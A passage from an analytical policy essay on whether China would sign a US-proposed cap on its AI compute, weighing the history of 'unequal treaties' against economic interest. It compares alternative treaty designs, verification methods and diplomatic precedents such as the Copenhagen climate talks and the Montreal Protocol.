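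Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, finds that survey respondents are less emotional about the United States than people on the Chinese internet. Morning Consult's *Chinese consumers aren't gung ho about the U.S. trade war* (2025) reports that 58% of about 1,200 adults polled in September 2025 wanted to keep China's tariffs on American goods, but many were open to easing the trade war.

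Premise 3 is probably true, but the measured disapproval is moderate and can shrink within months if people feel the economic harm of holding out. Nobody in these experiments read about a treaty with unequal terms or a limit on computing power, so we can only guess how much disapproval the words "unequal treaty" would add. People living under a government that punishes some criticism may also understate their disapproval.

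### What leaders can do about it

Premise 4 is the weakest of the five. Quek and Johnston tested four other ways for a leader to back down, and all four raised approval above the starting level. The leader could promise economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, cite the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accept mediation by the United Nations.

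At least two of these would suit a compute deal. Leaders could say the chips would help Chinese industry develop, and an international body could join the talks so that China didn't seem to be yielding to Washington.

The history of humiliation can help a leader who wants to compromise. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), one about an imaginary crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague, empty threats. According to a summary by PoliSciData, approval also rose when official messages presented restraint as a way to succeed later. Appeals to past foreign injustice increased approval of diplomacy.

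A Chinese leader could therefore describe the base deal as patience: China was once weak because it fell behind in technology, and it will accept a temporary limit to get the chips it needs to catch up. This is the best defence of the deal, and it works for a cap that expires in five years, but a permanent cap would leave the leader with no later success to promise. Permanence is also the feature that makes the deal most like an unequal treaty.

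The government can also control how much people hear. In August 2012, during a dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea, the authorities kept calls for a boycott of Japanese goods out of public view, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Diaoyu-Senkaku Crisis Tests Resilience of Beijing's Japan Diplomacy*. In 2005, officials had closed an online petition for a boycott after it collected about 2 million signatures.

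In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands, and large protests and boycotts broke out in China. The authorities tolerated them at first and then stopped them. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that when Beijing allows or stifles such protests, it shows foreigners how willing it is to compromise. Protests are risky and difficult to repress, so a government that lets them grow makes it harder for itself to compromise, and its tough position becomes more believable.

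Leaders can also cite public anger, as Deng did with Thatcher. In *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas*, her testimony to a US government commission, Weiss (2013) compared this tactic with American presidents' claims that Congress constrains them. She quotes Deng warning Japanese officials in 1987 that Chinese students had strong feelings about Japan and that further problems would become impossible to explain to the people. If protests against a compute deal appeared in Beijing, American negotiators would have to consider why the police were allowing them.

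The Chinese government has limited control over publicity. Yue found that what people wrote on Weibo about the trade war differed considerably from what officials and state newspapers said. The base deal would also be hard to hide, because American politicians would publish its terms and boast about the inspectors, and many of the engineers and executives who would care most about the cap know how to get around the censorship.

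Surveys are also weak evidence of what the few dozen people who could remove a Chinese leader think. Deng may have been thinking more of his colleagues than of the public when he warned about Li Hongzhang, and censors can't hide a treaty from the Politburo. A leader with a strong grip on the party, like Xi in 2026, could probably survive their complaints, but a weaker successor might not want to risk them.

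### What the chips are worth to Beijing

Premise 5 compares the political harm with the value of the chips but leaves out the computing power China would give up. Let *V* be the value to China of the American chips, *L* the value of the extra computing power it could have built without the cap, and *H* the political harm from the humiliation. China gains from signing only if *V* − *L* is greater than *H*.

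If *L* is larger than *V*, China should refuse even if *H* is zero. If *V* − *L* is larger than *H*, China should sign despite the humiliation. The history changes the decision only when *V* − *L* is positive but smaller than *H*. People who cite the unequal treaties to predict a refusal are assuming, usually without saying so, that the deal falls in that range.

The best evidence about *V* is what Beijing did when Washington offered powerful chips without asking for a cap. American regulators approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought any because the Chinese authorities objected. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) suggests four reasons:

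- Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips, so that the chip industry would grow.
- It didn't trust the United States to keep selling.
- Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with weaker chips.
- Officials cared more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about having the best model.

Beijing had good grounds for distrust. Nvidia designed an earlier chip, the H20, to comply with American rules and sold hundreds of thousands in China. Washington banned those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip.

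The commentary compares this policy with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment there until 2024. A government that patient might put up with several years of scarce computing power.

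In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire instead thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China's own production was so far below what its companies needed. If so, the tactic worked, since Trump approved the much stronger H200 that same month. But Beijing then kept out the H200 as well for about seven months. It may have been holding out for a still better chip, but a policy of refusing the chips seems more likely.

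In July 2026 Beijing partly gave way. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had asked for. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

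Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were still negligible in mid-July, and both governments were scrutinising them, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

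A quota of 200,000 H200s would still be useful. They would have about as much processing power as 260,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or at least a quarter of what Huawei would produce in 2026 under McGuire's middle assumptions. But the quota is only a fifteenth of the 3 million H200s that he thought could give China, in one year, computing power that its own factories wouldn't match until 2028 or 2029.

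Chinese companies clearly need more computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. In November 2026 it reportedly cut off long conversations and set daily limits for free users (Lim 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The remote-access rule may make the shortage worse.

The two kinds of evidence conflict, but one concerns the companies and the other concerns the government. The companies want chips now, while the government wants a chip industry and is willing to make the companies wait. Only the government could sign the base deal. If it won't let companies buy all the H200s they want when no cap is attached, it seems unlikely to accept a permanent cap to get more of them.

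This argument is strong but not conclusive. Washington could offer newer chips than the H200, and a written promise of supply might ease the fear that it would cut China off again. *V* can also change. Beijing allowed no H200s in May 2026 but allowed some in July, presumably because the shortage was hurting, and it might want a great many in 2028.

*L* is the bigger obstacle. The base deal counts Chinese chips towards the cap, so Huawei would eventually have to stop selling to Chinese data centres or sell them only replacements for old machines. That would defeat the policy that Beijing has been putting up with the shortage to pursue. Unless Chinese leaders privately expect Huawei to fail, *V* − *L* is probably negative. In that case China would refuse however small the humiliation, and the argument doesn't need premise 5.

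Masterson proposes in his thesis that feeling humiliated makes people less sensitive to the losses a conflict would bring. If so, it is harder to treat humiliation as one loss among several, because a larger offer of chips might not make up for insulting terms. Yue's results point the other way, at least for doves, who became more sensitive to economic losses as the trade war went on, while hawks changed less.

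### Signing and then breaking the deal

The second half of the conclusion, that China might sign and then cheat, doesn't follow from the five premises. A leader who feared public humiliation would suffer most of it on the day of the signing. Secretly building a sixteenth unit afterwards wouldn't win back any approval, because the public wouldn't know.

China would have an incentive to cheat because it gets its 5 extra units early, and after that the cap only holds it back. Any government in that position would be tempted, and China's record on the missile pledges shows that it sometimes gives in. American negotiators should worry about verification whatever they think of the century of humiliation.

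History might matter more if China decided to leave the deal openly. The phrase "unequal treaty" could be more dangerous to the deal ten years after the signing than during the talks, because a leader who had inherited the deal could become popular by denouncing it in those terms, as Chinese governments did when they renounced the old treaties in the 1920s.

### India and the rival explanation

Perhaps the unequal treaties have little to do with why China would refuse, and any strong state would reject a permanently lower rank. The United States had no century of humiliation, but no American president would sign a deal that capped American compute, left China's unlimited, and sent inspectors to data centers in Virginia. Trump has been reluctant to accept even guardrails that would apply to everyone.

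India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual example. India complained that the treaty was discriminatory, but it also had a military reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, since it had fought a war with China in 1962 and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later.

India did accept a one-sided bargain when the terms were different. In 2008 it gained access to foreign nuclear fuel and reactors in return for opening part of its civilian nuclear programme to international inspectors. It accepted no limit on its weapons and still didn't join the treaty. Left-wing parties thought the deal tied India too closely to Washington and withdrew their support from the government, which survived a confidence vote in July by 275 votes to 256.

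That bargain resembles the base deal without the ceiling. India was willing to admit inspectors and face criticism at home in exchange for technology, as long as it could keep building what it considered essential. China might do the same for the same reason.

India is an imperfect comparison because Britain ruled it until 1947, and Masterson devotes a chapter to its own stories of national humiliation. We can't infer from India's refusal that a country without a history of foreign domination would also have refused. But India refused without China's particular history, so the unequal treaties are a less distinctive explanation than they first appear.

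The two explanations make different predictions about a mutual cap that is worded equally but hurts China. Suppose both countries agreed to freeze their compute at today's level, with the same inspections in each. The United States would keep its 100 units and China its 10. A different deal could look insulting but help China. China alone would accept a cap of 40 units and American inspectors, but it would also receive a large supply of chips at a time when it could build only 12 units by itself.

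| Deal | If humiliation matters most | If interest and rank matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Base deal, with a China-only cap of 15 | China refuses | China refuses, unless it expects to build little by itself |
| Mutual freeze at 100 and 10 | China objects much less | China refuses, perhaps more firmly than it refuses the base deal |
| China-only cap of 40, when it could build 12 | China refuses | China probably accepts, if the cap has an end date |

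The humiliation explanation can be partly defended against the second row. Since the Belgian treaty of 1928, Chinese critics have attacked equal wording that hid unequal effects, and they could attack the freeze in the same way. But if humiliation can explain a refusal whether the terms look equal or unequal, it predicts very little.

China's past choices give each explanation some support. Its refusal of the 1963 test ban and its acceptance of the missile pledges fit the interest explanation better. But China accepted penalties in Article 7.4 once both countries could impose them, which suggests that appearances matter too, although the right to impose penalties also had practical value.

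Wording may therefore decide the outcome when the substance is tolerable. But a freeze at 10 to 1 would be hard for China to accept on substance, and rewriting "China shall not" as "neither party shall" wouldn't give China any more chips.

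## Terms and wording that might avoid the charge

Negotiators could change the terms of the base deal, for example by binding the United States as well or by letting the limit expire. They could also keep the terms and change who announces them and in what words. Changing the terms usually removes more of the five marks of an unequal treaty, but it also requires larger concessions from Washington.

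### The same ceiling for both countries

The most obvious change is to give both countries the same ceiling, but its effect depends on how high the ceiling is. In the table, the United States has 100 units of compute at signing and China has 10. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that each country would double its compute every year without a ceiling.

| Common ceiling | United States | China | US reaches it after | China reaches it after |
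|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Must shut down 85 units | May add 5 | Already above it | 7 months |
| 120 | May add 20 | May add 110 | 3 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 300 | May add 200 | May add 290 | 19 months | 4 years 11 months |

A ceiling of 15 would apply the base deal's number to both countries and require the United States to dismantle most of its computing power. A ceiling of 120 would limit only the United States for more than three years. Either ceiling would remove the one-way duties and China's fixed lower rank, since China could eventually catch up, but the United States would give up its lead.

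Washington would give up less under a percentage limit. Suppose each country promised to expand its present stock by no more than half. China could then have 15 units, as in the base deal, and the United States could have 150. The wording would be equal, but it would freeze the American lead at 10 to 1. Zhou Gengsheng complained that the Belgian treaty's reciprocal terms hid an unequal relationship, and his complaint would apply here almost word for word. China would still do better than under the base deal, because the United States could not reach 300.

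### A ratio that narrows

Washington might prefer a ratio, since American policy already aims at one. But a ratio would write China's inferiority into the agreement. It could even require China to give up computing power it already has. If the United States had 100 units and China had 10, a limit of 20 to 1 would require China to scrap half of its units on signing.

A ratio that narrowed on a fixed schedule would be easier to defend in Beijing:

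| | United States | Agreed ratio | China's limit | China's limit in the base deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 8 to 1 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Year 3 | 200 | 5 to 1 | 40 | 15 |
| Year 6 | 300 | 3 to 1 | 100 | 15 |

China would start with less than under the base deal and end with far more. A Chinese leader could present the lower rank as temporary and point to its end date. But China's limit would depend on American decisions. If the United States stayed at 100 units, China could have only 33 in year 6.

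The best-known treaty of this kind is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In return, those two countries agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The treaty lasted more than a decade, but Japanese nationalists hated the ratio, and Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. A proud government can evidently accept an unequal ratio, but later governments may abandon it, especially if the ratio never improves.

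### A limit on each training run

Negotiators could limit the size of individual training runs and leave both countries' stocks of computing power alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone.

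The draft measures training in FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. It sets two thresholds:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

These limits are strict enough that neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI could retrain some models they have already built. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two to four years to reach the upper threshold, which helps explain why the draft exempts smaller groups of chips.

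A limit on training runs would preserve more of the American advantage than a common ceiling on stocks of computing power. Suppose no run could use more than 5 units for three months. China, with 10 units, could carry out two such runs at once, and the United States, with 100, could carry out twenty. American companies could also serve ten times as many users as Chinese companies. They would lose only the ability to train a bigger model than anyone in China.

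This design removes the one-sided obligations and most of the permanent lower status, and it leaves room for China's "AI+" policy. A Chinese critic could still compare it with the nuclear test bans, because the draft lets people continue to use current AI. Whoever trained the strongest models before the deadline would keep them, much as the United States kept what it had learned from a thousand tests.

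Beijing might like the draft's institutions. The United States and China would be the initial members of the agreement's governing council, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. China would have a privileged status, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the coalition would restrict chip exports to non-members and could impose sanctions on them. China would then be enforcing, against developing countries whose support it wants, the kind of controls it has condemned for years.

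### Who inspects, and what they could find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Most of the more technical methods still needed years of research.

A deal that lets American inspectors into Chinese data centers would look much less like an unequal treaty if Chinese inspectors could also enter American data centers. The United States would have to open more buildings than China, since it has ten times as much compute. American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors seeing their methods, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American inspectors. China would look even less subordinate if an international body carried out the inspections.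 China already accepts international inspections for chemical weapons, though not in its most secret computing facilities.

Checking chips from a distance reveals less to outsiders. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. They rate both this method and on-site inspection as highly effective, but they rate inspection as invasive and this method as "not invasive". The method relies on security features in the chip, so it would work better for the 5 units that the United States supplied than for Huawei's chips, unless Huawei added features that Americans trusted.

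The other methods range from checking shipping papers to demanding that a customer return a randomly chosen chip. All are designed for American controls on American exports, so they would give the base deal the same one-way supervision that Chinese academics disliked in 2019. The methods could serve a mutual agreement, but American auditors would then have to share the work.

Even an on-site inspection can fail to detect smuggling. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

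Finding undeclared chips is harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would be the first part to fail as the permitted amount of compute fell. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 1.12 million are attributed to China. Epoch had located the buildings that hold 15% of the world total, although it was looking only for large sites.

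Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If China's 10 units are those 1.12 million chips, one unit is about 112,000 chips. This is only a rough guide because it treats every chip as equal to an H100. China could hide the forbidden sixteenth unit in about a dozen data centres that each draw just under 10 megawatts.

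Inspectors would need more advanced tools to check a limit on training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. A meter inside each chip that counted calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that shows tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of trying to make tampering impossible.

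Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that inspectors could use sooner, which is to slow the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, because that requires little data to pass in or out, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

A limit on the total number of chips is the easiest to verify, but Beijing would find it hard to accept if it applied only to China. A limit on training runs is easier to apply equally but harder to verify.

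### An expiry date and a right to leave

An expiry date would be easy to draft and would help a great deal. A cap that expired after five years would make China's lower rank temporary instead of permanent. A right to leave with 60 days' notice, like the one in the Phase One trade deal, would remove one feature of an unequal treaty, the lack of a free exit.

To stop China from taking the 5 extra units and leaving, negotiators could schedule delivery of one unit a year for five years. If China left after two years, it would keep 2 extra units instead of 5. But China would also get less at the start and would have to trust the United States to keep delivering. After the reversals over the H20, Beijing would probably want some chips in advance or a penalty for late delivery.

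| Change to the base deal | Marks it removes | Marks it leaves | Cost to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 120 | One-way duties, lower rank | Threat, no free exit | Most of its lead, within about four years |
| Growth of 50% for each | One-way duties | Threat, lower rank in practice, no free exit | Any growth beyond 150 |
| Narrowing ratio | Permanence of the lower rank | Threat, and the lower rank for some years | A lead that shrinks on a known schedule |
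| Same limit on every training run | One-way duties, most of the lower rank | Threat, no free exit | The ability to train bigger models than China |
| Inspection by both sides or an international body | Most of the resemblance to foreign powers on Chinese soil | The cap itself | Outsiders in American data centres |
| Five-year term and 60 days' notice | No free exit, permanence of the lower rank | Threat, one-way duties | A risk that China leaves with the chips |

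None of these changes removes the threat, which comes from what Washington does before and during the talks. The United States could address it by promising to keep selling H200s whether or not China signed, or by suspending the remote-access rule before negotiations began, but it would lose bargaining power either way.

### The American lead

American critics would say that an equal cap gives away an advantage that American companies paid for. Scher and colleagues accept this. They write that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", and they list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, harm to financial markets and the risk of secrets leaking through inspections.

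They think the trade-off is worthwhile because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. They also think the lead is short in time. In late 2025, they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, so a 10-to-1 lead in chips might amount to a lead of only half a year in ability.

That reply won't persuade everyone. More chips also let a country run more experiments and more AI researchers, so a lead in compute could produce a growing lead in ability. Amodei expects tighter controls to widen the gap. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, or who trusts the United States to manage it, has little reason to give up the prospect of a growing lead to get China to sign an agreement.

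The disagreement over equal caps is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is. An equal cap would defeat Washington's purpose if it mainly wants to stay ahead of China. But if Washington mainly fears losing control of AI, the base deal is badly designed, because it leaves the country with the most compute free to build whatever it likes.

### Parallel announcements

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets in Beijing without signing a treaty. The text printed in the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) lists what each country "intends" to do. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and it would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. To explain the different targets, the text cites "common but differentiated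 responsibilities", a principle from the UN climate convention under which rich countries do more.

The two governments took care over the order of names. The American version begins with the United States and Obama, while the Chinese version, which Lan (2014) printed in the China Daily article *China, US promise to reduce emissions*, begins with China and Xi.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, this was the first time China had agreed that its emissions would peak. Beijing had accepted a limit on something central to its economy and could call the limit its own policy. The missile pledges took a similar form.

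In a compute version, China might state that it intends to hold its stock at around 15 units until 2031, and the United States might state that it intends to license chips and keep its own training runs below a certain size. Neither government would sign a treaty, and either could change its policy. This would remove one mark of an unequal treaty, the lack of a free exit, and make the one-way duties less obvious.

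But the climate targets were more demanding for the United States in the short run, since China could let its emissions rise for another 16 years while American emissions fell. The base deal is more demanding for China, and the words "intends to" wouldn't hide that if the United States only promised to sell chips. The American announcement would also need to include some real restraint.

Washington would also lose a good deal of certainty. The 2014 announcement provided for no inspectors or penalties. Mitch McConnell, soon to become Senate majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", and in 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement it had helped to produce. Chinese negotiators would remember that American intentions can change with an election.

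### Copenhagen and outside checks

Five years before the Beijing announcement, China fought hard against outside targets and checks at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. It brought its own target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Eco-Business' *China climate goal faces test of trust* quotes the envoy Xie Zhenhua calling this "a domestic voluntary action" that was nevertheless binding, because "Chinese people stick to their word".

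China was willing to accept some outside checks on its emissions measures. Its climate ambassador, Yu Qingtai, said foreigners could verify measures they had helped pay for, according to Graham-Harrison and Stanway's *China says no emissions checks without foreign funds*. He expected this to cover only a very small proportion of China's plans. The Hindu reports that China, India, Brazil and South Africa took the same position in a joint draft.

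Lee's *China Fears Climate Change Openness* describes how Obama and Hillary Clinton sought wider access by offering to help create a $100 billion-a-year fund for poor countries if all major nations accepted "transparent verification". China held out and got most of what it wanted. Under the UNFCCC's *The Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developing countries would check their own measures and report every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Only measures with foreign support would be subject to full international checks.

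If China applied Yu's rule to the base deal, American inspectors could count the 5 units the United States supplied but not the other 10. As with company-level monitoring, Washington couldn't tell from that count whether China had exceeded 15.

China also opposed a global goal of halving emissions from their 1990 level by 2050. Cao calculates in *When China said “no”* that the goal would have limited the world to 10.5 billion tonnes, half of the 21 billion it emitted in 1990. China alone had emitted 6 billion tonnes in 2005 and was growing fast enough to need the entire 10.5 billion. Cao concludes that China refused because the goal would have restricted its development, which supports self-interest more than humiliation as the explanation.

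More strangely, China had the rich countries' own target, a cut of 80%, removed from the text, according to the British writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room. The Daily Beast repeats his account of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, asking, "Why can't we even mention our own targets?" Lynas thought China wanted Obama to take the blame for a weak agreement. A simpler possibility is that China objected because anyone can subtract the rich countries' share from a world total to find what is left for the rest. Similarly, a treaty that limited the world to 150 units of compute and the United States to 120 would leave only 30 units for China and everyone else, even if it never mentioned China.

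The law article *Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* observes that under the accord "no one would be subject to binding targets". The United States, China and India could each claim success. An AI agreement that achieved equality by binding no one would avoid the charge of being an unequal treaty, but it wouldn't limit anything.

The change between 2009 and 2014 was only partly a matter of wording, since China described its target as its own in both years. By 2014 it had air pollution to deal with and was trying to make its economy less dependent on heavy industry, so a peak in emissions suited it better. Parallel statements probably helped Beijing announce a step it was already becoming willing to take.

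### Later deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, openly gave developing countries different terms. Those that used little of the chemicals could wait ten years longer than rich countries to comply. China and India stayed out at first because replacing the chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost. China joined in 1991. Rich countries had to stop nearly all use of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

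The unequal terms favoured the weaker countries and eventually ended in the same rule for everyone, so China had no reason to call them humiliating. A compute treaty could copy this by applying a ceiling of 120 units to the United States at once and to every other country ten years later, with a fund to build data centres in poor countries. That would fit China's demand for equal rights and its promises to the developing world. But it would also let China build freely for a decade, so it would do little for an American government that wanted a Chinese limit soon.

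China also has a weaker case for special treatment than it did in 1991. In September 2025 its premier said that it would not seek new benefits as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations. Advanced chips also differ from CFCs, which had substitutes and almost no military importance.

The main opponent of a global treaty may be the United States rather than China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked the United States and China to coordinate on AI security risks, and in July he had called for shared rules and technical standards.

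### Limits on ability instead of chips

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, describe such limits in *People must remain in control of the future* as part of keeping people in control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company could pass each threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved.

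OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on (geometric) average, its perplexity is 10. Lower scores are better, so a limit would ban models that score below a certain number without proof of safety.

Such a limit would treat an American and a Chinese company alike, and it would first bind whichever had the best model. China could have as many chips as it liked. This design has the fewest marks of an unequal treaty, but it is also the least complete. OpenAI doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

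Checking would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart point out that testers have to make sure both that they are examining the real model and that neither side can steal secrets during the test. A government could show testers a weaker model and hide its best one, and a stored model is much easier to hide than a data centre.

Chinese officials might also object to who chose the measure. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes complementary national and international standards, but one section is headed "The United States should lead". Chinese diplomats complained that others had written the missile guidelines, and they could make the same complaint here. They might prefer another American plan, published by the AI Futures Project in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across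 more companies and countries.

No Chinese official appears to have answered OpenAI's proposal in its first few days. The closest to a response was Guo Jiakun's criticism of "fear-mongering" on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he spoke after Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei had called for a slowdown. He didn't say whether China would accept a limit that applied to everyone.

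### Side letters and boasts

Suppose the public treaty sets the same ceiling of 120 units for both countries, and a secret letter commits China to stay below 15. Each government could then tell its critics what those critics wanted to hear.

This kind of arrangement has bad associations in China. In September 1918 the government in Beijing secretly exchanged notes with Japan about railways and troops in Shandong, and its envoy wrote that China "gladly" agreed. Japan used the notes at the Paris Peace Conference the next year to support its claim to Germany's rights in the province. On 4 May 1919 students in Beijing burned the house of one official they blamed and beat up the envoy, Zhang Zongxiang. The government had to dismiss both men.

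A secret letter on compute would probably become public sooner. American law requires the government to report international agreements to Congress, even secret ones, and members who disliked the deal would have reason to leak it. The letter would then look worse than an open cap of 15, because Chinese leaders would have concealed it.

Even without a leak, a boast by an American president could do similar damage. He would need to persuade Congress and voters to support the agreement, and the easiest argument would be that he had forced China to accept a limit. Judging by the survey experiments on backing down, that claim would be especially unwelcome in Beijing. The two governments could agree on what to say at the signing, but nobody could stop the president from saying something else at a later rally.

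If a president claimed that the treaty bound only China, the harm would depend on the treaty's terms. If both countries had a ceiling of 120, the claim would be false, and Beijing could publish the treaty to prove it. The claim would be true if China had secretly promised to stay below 15.
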